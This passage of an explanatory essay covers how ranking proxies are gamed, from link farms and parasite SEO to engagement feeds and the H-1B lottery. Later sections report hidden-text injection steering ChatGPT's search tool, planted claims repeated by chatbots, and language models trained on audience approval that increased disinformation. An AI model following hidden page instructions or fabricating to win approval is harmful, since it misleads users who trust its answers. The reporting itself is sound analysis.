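Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. Brin and Page pictured a surfer who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score reflects how often the surfer lands on it. Each score depends on others, so a computer starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they settle.

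A page with no incoming links scores 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. Suppose somebody creates 1,000 such pages, each with a single link to the same target. The target then scores

0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × 0.15 = 127.65,

which is 851 times the score of a page with no links. This is a link farm. It works because the formula gives every new page a small score that its owner can pass on, and a new page costs almost nothing.

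*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Zoltán Gyöngyi and colleagues, 2004) removes the free score that PageRank gives every page through its surfer's random jumps. In TrustRank, the jumps lead only to a small set of sites that people have checked, so a page that can't be reached from those sites scores zero, and so does a farm of a thousand such pages. The researchers reported that fewer than 200 checked sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web.

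An adversary then needs a link from a page that already has a good score. One link from a page that scores 1,500 and contains ten links adds 0.85 × 1,500 / 10 = 127.5, as much as the farm did. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021) describes the best-known case of borrowed links. Many irrelevant pages linked to the retailer J.C. Penney, which rose in Google's results just before the holiday shopping season. *The New York Times* exposed the scheme in 2011, and Google moved the retailer's pages far down the rankings.

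In April 2012 Google released Penguin, an update that lowered the ranking of sites with manipulative links. People could now harm a competitor by pointing bad links at its site. Later that year Google gave site owners a tool for disowning links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to discount bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to. If a rule ignores a fake feature instead of punishing it, nobody has a reason to fake it, even on somebody else's page.

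### Content farms and mass-produced pages

Content farms studied what people searched for and paid writers small sums to produce pages on those subjects in bulk. The pages were original and on topic, so they didn't need hidden words, but many were poor. Their owners had little reason to improve them because the pages earned money from advertisements. A page had to look useful enough to attract searchers, but if it fully answered their question, they had no need to click on an advertisement.

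Google responded in February 2011 with Panda, which it said noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of searches in the United States. To develop it, Google had asked human testers questions about a sample of sites, such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card details. Engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites people trusted from those they didn't. Google warned that poor pages on one part of a site could lower the ranking of the rest. Any score shared by a whole site also helps weak pages on strong sites, and publishers later found that they could sell this advantage.

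Software has since made it even easier to mass-produce pages. In March 2024 Google replaced its ban on automatically generated spam with one on "scaled content abuse", which covers pages produced in bulk mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or programs write them. Google said its changes that spring reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, based on its own definition of low quality. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) lists another spam update that August.

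These updates have also hit pages that Google wanted to keep. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Google staff met with independent publishers who had lost their search traffic. Google reportedly acknowledged that the algorithm had unintentionally destroyed good sites, but offered no compensation or quick route to recovery. The publishers had a grievance, so their account is not neutral, but it fits Hill's second hypothesis that a refined rule will reject some good prospects.

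### The imbalance of effort

Fixes gradually stop working, partly because a manipulator can spend far more effort on a page than a search engine can. Suppose an engine scores 10 billion pages, spending a thousandth of a second on each. That takes 116 days on one machine, or just under three hours on 1,000. A manipulator who works on one page for ten hours spends 36 million times as long on it as the engine does.

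Search engines use proxies because they don't have the resources to examine every page closely. They therefore catch manipulation that is common and easy to recognise, such as link farms and copied text, but tend to miss careful manipulation of a single page. Using several proxies doesn't remove the problem, because together they amount to one complicated proxy. This combined proxy is harder to manipulate, so fewer people succeed, but each of them gains more.

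The imbalance is smaller than these figures suggest. A search engine's owner only needs to look closely at pages that many people are about to see, can change the formula without warning, and has logs of what people do after they click. Authors don't control their visitors, so if most visitors return within seconds and choose another result, that is evidence against the page. Engineers can also use the logs to check whether a proposed change to the formula would have promoted the pages that people preferred. Manipulators can write programs that imitate searchers, but for a popular query the fake searchers would have to outnumber a great many real ones. Rare queries are easier targets, because a few hundred false clicks could outweigh all the genuine ones.

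Penalties also deter some people. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year through search, and a trick would add $50,000 but cost the firm $500,000 if discovered. The trick stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 10%. But someone with a hundred disposable sites has little to lose on any of them, so they can try risky tricks first, and more cautious firms can adopt the ones that go unpunished.

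Some penalties fall on people who did nothing wrong. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026), John Mueller of Google has confirmed that a domain's history of spam can cause problems "for a while" even when it has a new owner and a new website. Fear of penalties may also stop honest authors from making harmless changes that would help people find their pages.

### A year of product-review searches

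Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tried to measure the result of this contest in *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024). From October 2022 to September 2023, they repeatedly ran the same 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, collecting Google's results through Startpage, a search site that relays them. They were interested in affiliate links, through which a page's owner earns a commission when a reader buys something. A reviewer who uses these links profits from attracting buyers whether or not the review is any good.

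Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most search results did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text, and large affiliate spam campaigns reached the results of all three engines. Google's updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect on spam. Over the year, the amount of affiliate spam in Google's results fell somewhat, while text quality declined on all three engines.

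A Google spokesperson replied that the study looked narrowly at product reviews and did not reflect the quality of search in general, and that it had found Google improving and outperforming the other engines. Both points are fair. The study also used proxies for quality, but an excellent review can contain affiliate links and plain sentences, and the researchers did not ask searchers whether they had found what they needed. The results are good evidence that commercial pages are heavily over-represented, but weaker evidence about how many of those pages are bad.

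### Rented reputation

A seller of weight-loss pills can't easily build a site that people trust, but it can pay to appear on one. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining site reputation abuse*, describes how an outside company places content, such as a payday-loan comparison, in a section of a university or news site, where it ranks well because of the site around it. Marketers call this parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). One practitioner put the price in 2024 at $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host. If each new customer is worth $50, a $2,000 placement pays for itself after 40 customers.

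Google announced a policy against this on March 5, 2024, and began enforcing it on May 5. Rijo reports that a day later the coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking. Forbes and the Wall Street Journal had already blocked theirs. Google enforced the policy through manual actions, which are penalties a human reviewer applies to part of a site. It had promised automated enforcement, but held back because it wanted to be very careful.

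Google had difficulty deciding how much a host had to do for outside material to count as its own. In September 2024 it added worked examples and the idea of close oversight to its documentation, and ruled out services that mainly redistribute ready-made content. It then encountered publishers who could claim involvement through licensing agreements, part-ownership and other complicated arrangements. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), published on November 19, made the host's involvement irrelevant. The test became whether somebody had published the material to exploit the host's ranking signals.

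This refinement closed the loophole by replacing a criterion that reviewers can partly observe with one they have to infer. Google added that it doesn't take a site's claims about how it produced its content at face value. Its advice on moving an offending section shows that it objected to the use of an established site's reputation. Moving the section elsewhere on the same domain could count as evasion, and moving it to another established site might only transfer the problem, but moving it to a new domain with no reputation was far less likely to cause trouble. The same post said that, separately, Google's automated systems may score part of a site as though it stood alone if it is very different from the rest.

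The two approaches have different effects. Suppose a newspaper's site scores 80 and a rival coupon site scores 50. The newspaper might host either of two coupon sections, one that would score 30 on its own merits and one that would score 60. Suppose a manual action removes the section from the results.

| How the engine treats the section | Section worth 30 | Section worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| It shares the newspaper's score | 80, wrongly above the rival | 80, rightly above the rival |
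| It receives a manual action | Removed | Removed, though better than the rival |
| The engine scores it separately | 30, below the rival | 60, above the rival |

Separate scoring gives the right order in both cases, provided the engine can measure a section's quality without relying on the newspaper's reputation. Measuring it may take time, and the people who run the section can still try every other way of raising its score.

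### A dispute about the goal

In Hill's model the club's members agree on what they want, but Google's policy affected other businesses whose aims differed from Google's. The German company ActMeraki complained about the policy in April 2025, according to The Current, and publishers' groups raised similar concerns. On November 13 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, a law that requires the largest platforms to treat businesses that depend on them fairly. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content".

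Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* replied the same day that a site should not be able to pay for a better ranking, and that searchers who think they are dealing with a trusted site may be dealing with a scammer. It said that smaller creators supported the policy, and that a German court had dismissed a similar claim, finding the policy valid and consistently applied.

News Media Europe, a publishers' association, replied with *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), which rewrites Google's statement almost paragraph by paragraph. Where Google describes a spammer paying a publisher, the reply describes a struggling newspaper accepting a sponsored section to pay for its journalism. The association also called the enforcement opaque and algorithmic. The claim that it is algorithmic is doubtful, since Rijo describes manual actions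 by human reviewers, though Google's separate scoring of unusual sections is automated.

Google and the publishers agree on what happens when a newspaper hosts a payday-loan page, but disagree about whether the page belongs in the intended set. Google holds that a good ranking belongs to the page that earned it, while the publishers treat their reputation as an asset they may rent out, like advertising space. More data on searchers' satisfaction would help with Google's version of the question but would not settle how much weight newspapers' finances deserve. PPC Land's coverage adds the interest of small sites, which have no reputation to rent and must compete with sites that do.

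Google faced a possible fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and offered changes to its search spam policy, as Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reported in May. Google published its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) on August 28. Since August 30, manual actions under the policy have not affected results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate a section from its host site there, so that the section comes to rank independently. Manual actions work as before elsewhere, so the same coupon page can rank differently in Paris and New York.

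The new guidance also makes the host's involvement a factor again. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse (Parasite SEO) Policy*, reviewers everywhere now ask whether the host contributed enough input, oversight or content for a section to be fully part of the site. They consider whether the section's design and quality match the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical material appears elsewhere. A coupon section is unlikely to receive a manual action if the publisher curates it for its own readers, labels it as commercial and takes responsibility for it.

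Google used oversight as a criterion, dropped it because publishers could claim it too easily, and restored it after complaints that the stricter version caught legitimate business. The four factors are proxies for oversight, and a partner can match a newspaper's typography more easily than it can get an editor to oversee its work. Google says the factors are not a checklist, which leaves reviewers room to notice when a partner meets them without real oversight.

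Google says it has adjusted its enforcement and remains committed to the policy. The Commission's spokesman, however, welcomed the policy's "repeal" and said the Commission would monitor how Google applied the new version, according to Reuters' *Alphabet's Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026) reported that in November Google began telling owners of previously penalised sites that the earlier manual actions no longer affected results in the EEA. Researchers could use this regional difference to compare the same searches with and without manual actions, although the EEA also differs from other markets in other ways.

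### Where consultants draw the line

Search consultants, who optimise websites for a living, have to decide what counts as gaming without a regulator. Malte Ziewitz studied consultants in the United Kingdom in ethnographic research summarised in Kozlowska's article. Search companies publish guidelines on good and bad optimisation, but Ziewitz found that consultants often work in the area between. He calls working out what is acceptable there "ethical work", and argues that designers should expect it of anyone an algorithm scores, instead of dividing users into good and bad.

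Publishing something that people want to read clearly improves a site, while buying links from unrelated pages only raises its score. Much ordinary optimization work is harder to classify. If a consultant rewrites a title in the words customers use, the page is no better to read, but the people it would help are more likely to find it.

Kozlowska asks whether trading links is acceptable if buying them isn't, and whether a struggling small business deserves more latitude than J.C. Penney. By Bambauer and Zarsky's definition, the size of the business makes no difference, since the links improve neither firm's pages. But a small firm with a good page may be invisible unless it gets links the way its competitors do, much as qualified applicants had to fake points to clear the club's raised cut-off. Calling that firm a cheat ignores that the system put it in this position.

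Ziewitz's argument is less persuasive when applied to J.C. Penney. Links from irrelevant pages gave searchers no useful information, whatever the intent of the people who arranged them. His fieldwork is better evidence that a large middle ground exists than that the ends of the range are unclear. Kozlowska suggests that designers could ask before launch whether their product will create an industry devoted to interpreting it.

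### AI-written answers

Search companies now often place an answer above the list of links, written by a language model that draws on several pages and usually cites them. This narrows the selection to the few pages the model uses, and authors compete to be among them.

*GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, gave this competition its name in 2023. The researchers collected 10,000 queries, rewrote source pages in nine ways, and measured how much of the answer came from each source and how early that material appeared. The best rewriting raised a page's visibility by up to 40%. In one test they rewrote all the sources for an answer at once. With the method they highlighted, the source that had ranked fifth in ordinary search gained 115% in visibility, while the top-ranked source lost 30% on average. The study didn't measure whether the answers became more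 accurate, so it can't separate improvement from gaming. Its models are also now several generations old.

Hidden text, which site owners used to manipulate search engines in the 1990s, also worked on ChatGPT's search tool. In December 2024 *The Guardian* tested the tool on a mock product page for a camera. When the page contained hidden text favouring the camera, the tool's answer was entirely positive, even if the visible reviews were negative.

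Estimates of how often chatbots repeat planted claims vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda in 33% of their responses. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. NewsGuard had chosen claims that it knew the network was spreading, and some of its prompts were deliberately leading, so its 33% does not come from a random sample. Alyukov and colleagues attributed most of the references to a lack of coverage by reputable sources rather than to successful manipulation.

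In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain exploited a gap of this kind as a test. He published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. He had invented everything on it, including a hot-dog-eating championship. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. This was lying rather than gaming in Hill's sense, but no fact-check prevented it. The test was also easy because nobody else had written on the subject.

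Google told the BBC that its ranking systems keep results 99% free of spam, but that figure is compatible with frequent failure on obscure searches, which make up a small part of the total. OpenAI said that it works to disrupt covert attempts to influence its tools, and both companies said that they warn users about mistakes. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) recorded that by June Google had said its spam policies also apply to AI answers, and had warned site owners against manipulating how often AI systems come across their names. Enforcement may be harder for AI answers, because a searcher can compare ten links but may never learn that a single answer rests on one page.

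## Recommender systems that reward engagement

Unlike a search engine, the feed on a social network or video site usually has no query, so its ranking program uses each person's past behavior to predict what they would like. Most feeds are built to increase engagement, which means clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. If the operator wants people to be glad of what they saw, engagement is a proxy for that goal.

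### How a feed scores an item

A recommender system collects candidate items and predicts how likely the user is to click on each one, reply to it or engage with it in other ways. For each item, it multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results, then shows the items with the highest totals first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten such predictions, including whether the reader would reply, retweet or linger for at least two minutes.

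Twitter published the weights its ranker gave to predicted reactions that spring. A like counted for 0.5, a retweet for 1 and a reply for 13.5, while a report to the moderators subtracted 369. A 1% chance of a report therefore cancelled a 27% chance of a reply. In January 2026 the company, by then called X, released code for a newer ranker that also adds up weighted predictions, but it left out the weights.

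Suppose a feed ranks posts by a score that gives a click a weight of 1, a reply 10 and each expected minute of viewing 1. An insulting post about cyclists scores 1.22 and a guide to fixing a tap scores 0.80. The insult ranks higher because so many people reply to it, although far fewer would choose to see it if they stopped to think. The operator then cuts the weight on replies to 2. The guide now ranks above the insult, but both rank below a video that holds back a promised surprise until the last second.

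| Item | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 2 | Would want it on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to fixing a tap | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 80% |
| Insult about cyclists | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.58 | 30% |
| Video that withholds its ending | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 25% |

If the operator also cut the weight on viewing time to 0.2, the insult would return to the top with a score of 0.34, against 0.33 for the video and 0.24 for the guide. No positive weights can put the guide above the video, because the video does at least as well on all three measures. The operator needs another signal to rank the guide first. If it could predict how likely people are to say they want more of the same, and gave that prediction a weight of 1, the guide would win with 1.52.

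### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how far Twitter's feed departs from what its users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

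The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
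| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose to those in the chronological feed, but they liked the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the ranking succeeded by its operator's metric.

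The study's main strength is its comparison with accounts people had chosen to follow, which separates the algorithm's effect from an existing taste for angry authors. But the separation is incomplete because people also find accounts to follow through the algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Germain Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 users to seven weeks with the algorithm on or off. Switching it on raised engagement and moved political opinions to the right, but switching it off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced.

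Participants in the Twitter audit were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and X has since replaced the ranking system that was audited. People who feel worse about their political opponents after reading a tweet may not feel that way for long. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which altering people's feeds had no significant effect on polarisation for up to three months.

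Changing how a feed is ranked can measurably affect how users feel about the other political party, at least in the short term. In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. When the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down, volunteers' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale.

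### Why people keep watching what they don't want

Operators may choose engagement because it sells advertisements, but the measure can mislead even an operator that cares only about its users' welfare, as *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows. The paper compares such an operator to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest who emptied it was hoping somebody would take it away.

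Their model divides each person into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item gives the reflective self a value v on average, as long as that self is still interested, and uses up time worth W. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self grabs the next item with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. When a person visits, the averages are:

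items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the time when it wants to leave but the impulsive self keeps going. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
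|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.846 | 0 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.60 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

The second and third versions both lengthen the average visit from 5 items to 6.5, so an operator who measures only visit length can't tell which one makes users better off and which makes them worse off. If the operator keeps increasing moreishness, visits grow to 7.5 items, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the operator can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

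Moreish content can also be good for users. In another of the model's examples, content that appeals more to impulse is also more valuable on reflection, and engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. Return visits are a better signal than time spent in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app again. Real people also open apps on impulse, though, so return visits are still a proxy.

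### The case for engagement signals

Sites collect far more engagement data than survey answers. Suppose a site shows a billion items a day, asks for an opinion after one view in 10,000, and gets a reply to 5% of its requests, or 5,000 answers. If users upload a million new videos that day, almost none of them will have even one answer, but many will have thousands of views. The site can train a program to predict the missing answers from behaviour, but the prediction is another proxy for what users think.

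A feed based on people's stated preferences can also have problems. From the twenty or so tweets that each participant had judged, Milli and colleagues selected the ten that the participant most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

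The researchers could reduce this problem by changing how they broke ties. When a reader wanted several tweets equally, they put those without hostility to political opponents or allies first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. They had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better.

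An operator can therefore use surveys to correct its engagement signals without giving them up. In the earlier example, predicted survey answers moved the guide to the top, but clicks and viewing time would still help the operator choose between two guides that people wanted equally.

### Creators who compete for engagement

All this could happen even if nobody made videos with the ranking in mind, but creators depend on the feed for their audience and learn what it promotes. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can add both quality, which takes a lot of effort and benefits viewers, and gaming tricks such as sensational headlines, which take little effort and make viewers worse off. Both raise engagement, but viewers leave if an item would give them less than they could get elsewhere.

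Suppose a viewer's net benefit is 1 + quality − tricks, and engagement is quality + tricks. A unit of quality costs the creator 1, tricks are free, and being recommended is worth 1. Viewers leave if their net benefit falls below zero. A creator who spends nothing on quality can therefore add at most 1 unit of tricks, for an engagement of 1. A rival who spends 0.5 on quality can add 1.5 units of tricks, for an engagement of 2, so the feed promotes the rival.

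Quality and clickbait therefore rise together, because an item with more clickbait needs more quality to keep its audience. Neither item gives the viewer any net benefit. If the feed picked items at random, creators would have no reason to add quality or clickbait, and viewers would get a net benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all viewers have the same tolerance for clickbait and would get some benefit from an item made without any effort, ranking by engagement always leaves them worse off than random recommendation. When tolerance varies, either method can be better for viewers.

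Making tricks harder can also lower quality. If each unit of tricks takes 0.5 units of effort, a creator whose total effort equals the full value of a recommendation can reach a quality of only one third, with tricks of four thirds, compared with a quality of 1 and tricks of 2 when tricks took no effort. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms should publish their ranking measures so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. This depends on viewers leaving an item that isn't worth their time. The impulsive viewers in Kleinberg and colleagues' model don't leave, so a creator who can hold them has less need to offer quality.

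Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in survey data from the Twitter audit. They used the tweet author's anger to represent tricks and the number of likes to represent quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 for tweets in the algorithm's feed. But likes are a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that anger attracts likes.

When viewers differ enough in how much clickbait they tolerate, ranking by quality can even produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. Under engagement ranking, each creator aims at one kind of viewer and has little reason to invest in quality for such a small audience. An operator that wants only engagement could therefore gain by rewarding quality instead, if it could measure it.

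### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site but make that time more valuable. Facebook was replacing one proxy, time spent passively reading and watching, with another that it hoped was closer to users' well-being.

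In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published details from internal documents about how Facebook scored posts. A like was worth one point, a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were to each other. Twenty long, angry comments could therefore earn a post more points than 500 likes. According to the newspaper, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism. Some European parties told the company they had shifted towards negative messages because of the change in scoring.

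Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like it existed, and that a ranking change was not their source. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice-president at the company, told the newspaper that people will exploit any such optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. The first reply addresses a broader charge than the one in the documents, because a ranking rule can reward people for writing more divisive posts even if divisions have older causes.

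A later refinement to Facebook's ranking seems to have worked. The company had for a time weighted emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as heavily as likes. *The Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that Facebook had cut the angry face's weight to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. The change did not affect angry comments, which still counted.

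### Spotify's 30 seconds

Spotify counts a stream once someone has listened for 30 seconds, and divides royalties largely by each track's share of streams. A 31-second track can therefore earn as much as a ten-minute one. In 2014 the band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of ten silent tracks, each slightly longer than 30 seconds, and asked fans to play it on repeat while they slept. It reportedly earned about $20,000 before Spotify had it taken down.

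People who sold recordings of rain or white noise could use the same method less openly, since their customers often listen all night. Eight hours of 31-second tracks produce about 929 streams, while eight hours of three-minute songs produce 160. In November 2023 Spotify announced that, from the following year, noise tracks would have to last at least two minutes to earn royalties, and each stream of one would earn only a fraction of what a music stream earns. If that fraction were a fifth, eight hours of two-minute noise tracks would earn as much as 240 / 5 = 48 music streams.

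This refinement reduces the reward for many kinds of tracks made to game the rule, not only silent albums. But somebody has to decide what counts as noise, so a seller can add a few piano notes to a recording of rain and call it ambient music. A song still counts as played after 30 seconds, so musicians gain nothing from writing longer ones.

Spotify also stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. It said these tracks earned an average of three cents a month, and that the money often never reached the artists because distributors have minimum payouts. The threshold makes it less profitable to upload huge numbers of tracks that each get a few plays. It also takes a little money from honest musicians with very small audiences, as expected under Hill's second hypothesis.

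In September 2024 US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. Unlike Vulfpeck's fans, who were real customers who left their phones on, the listeners in the alleged scheme were fake. A longer minimum play time wouldn't stop this kind of fraud, because software can play a track for any length of time. Spotify responded by charging labels and distributors for each track on which it found flagrant artificial streaming.

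### Language models trained to win an audience

A creator can now train a language model on an audience's reactions instead of slowly learning from those reactions personally. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what such training rewards. They used two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time and explained their preference.

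El and Zou then trained the writers on the messages that won. In one version, the writers also learned to predict the audience's explanations. The table gives results from that version, with wins counted against the same model before training.

| Task and model | Wins after training | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
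| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Contains disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Contains disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Contains disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but harmful behaviour still increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. In one example, the trained Qwen model reported 80 deaths from a bombing instead of the 78 in the article. Most of this behaviour consists of false statements rather than gaming in Hill's sense, but it follows from the same incentive. The audience rewarded messages that appealed to it and could not check them against the source.

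The evidence is stronger for some behaviours than for others. The rise in misrepresentation by Llama is no larger than the variation between repeated measurements, and in two of the three repetitions the rate was the same before and after training. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of personality. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns rose again. Disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

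El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to the result with the simulated audience. This shows that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that people would reward an invented claim after receiving the product. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalise fabrication and so reduce the effect.

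### When the platform sells the advantage

Platforms often say they keep their ranking rules secret because disclosure would help people game them. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, point out that some companies also sell such help. The company behind the FICO credit score sells a service that explains how the score works and what affects a customer's own result. The dating app Tinder announced a coaching service, Tinder Concierge, to help subscribers get more and better matches, but later abandoned the plan.

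A service of this kind can encourage improvement. A borrower who pays off high debts after learning that they lower her score may become safer to lend to. But someone who puts a dog in his profile photo because the app seems to favour pets has probably not become a better partner. Sax and Wang call both services gaming, but Hill's definition requires exploiting something unintended, and it is doubtful that help designed and sold by the rule's owner does this.

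Paid visibility is a clearer case, because the operator makes payment part of the rule. Groundwork Collaborative's *Swipe Right to Pay* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, states that Tinder charges up to $50 a month for features that include priority for a subscriber's likes. An article in the Taipei Times (2024) describes a 24-hour "Superboost" for £29.99, which the app advertised as bringing up to three times as many views as its ordinary Boost. The buyer follows the rule, but payment is weak evidence of whether two people would suit each other.

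Suppose 100 people share a fixed number of views equally, and 50 of them buy a boost that triples their weight. Each buyer then gets 1.5 times as many views as before, and everyone else gets half as many. If the other 50 also buy the boost, all 100 get their original number of views, and the platform has collected 100 fees. Sax and Wang object to this kind of service as "pay-to-win", since it favours people who can afford it.

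They also warn that a company that sells explanations has a reason to keep its system confusing. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. A platform can satisfy this duty with a brief general account and still charge for advice specific enough to act on.

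## Screening people for membership or admission

Work visas, donor hearts and job interviews are limited in number, so someone who passes the screen for one without serving its purpose takes the place of somebody the designers wanted. Wikipedia doesn't limit how many people can qualify to edit disputed articles, but its threshold also turns away people who would have been useful.

### Several lottery entries for one person

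The H-1B visa lets US employers hire foreign workers for jobs that require specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities. Demand exceeds the limit, so US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery. Since 2020 employers have entered it by submitting a short electronic registration for each person they hope to hire, at first for a fee of $10. Until 2024 USCIS counted each registration as a separate entry, so a person registered by five employers had five entries.

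By late April 2023, according to USCIS's *FY 2024 H-1B Initial Registration Period Updates* (2023), the agency had selected 110,791 of the 758,994 eligible registrations for the 2024 fiscal year. One entry therefore had a 14.6% chance. The chance that at least one of five entries succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.146)⁵ ≈ 0.55,

or 55%. Four extra registrations cost $40 and made a person almost four times as likely to win.

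Employers had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that the job offer was genuine and that they had not worked with anyone else to raise the person's chances unfairly, so companies that coordinated their entries were breaking the rules. But a person with five genuine offers from companies acting independently had the same advantage without breaking any rules. USCIS suspected collusion, but it is impossible to tell from the number of registrations how much of the increase came from it.

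| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For people with more than one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |

USCIS later put the number of people registered for 2024 at about 446,000. Of them, 350,103 had one entry each, so the other 96,000 or so averaged more than four each. If USCIS had instead drawn 110,791 different people, everyone would have had a chance of about 25%, and about 36,000 more of the people with one entry would have won.

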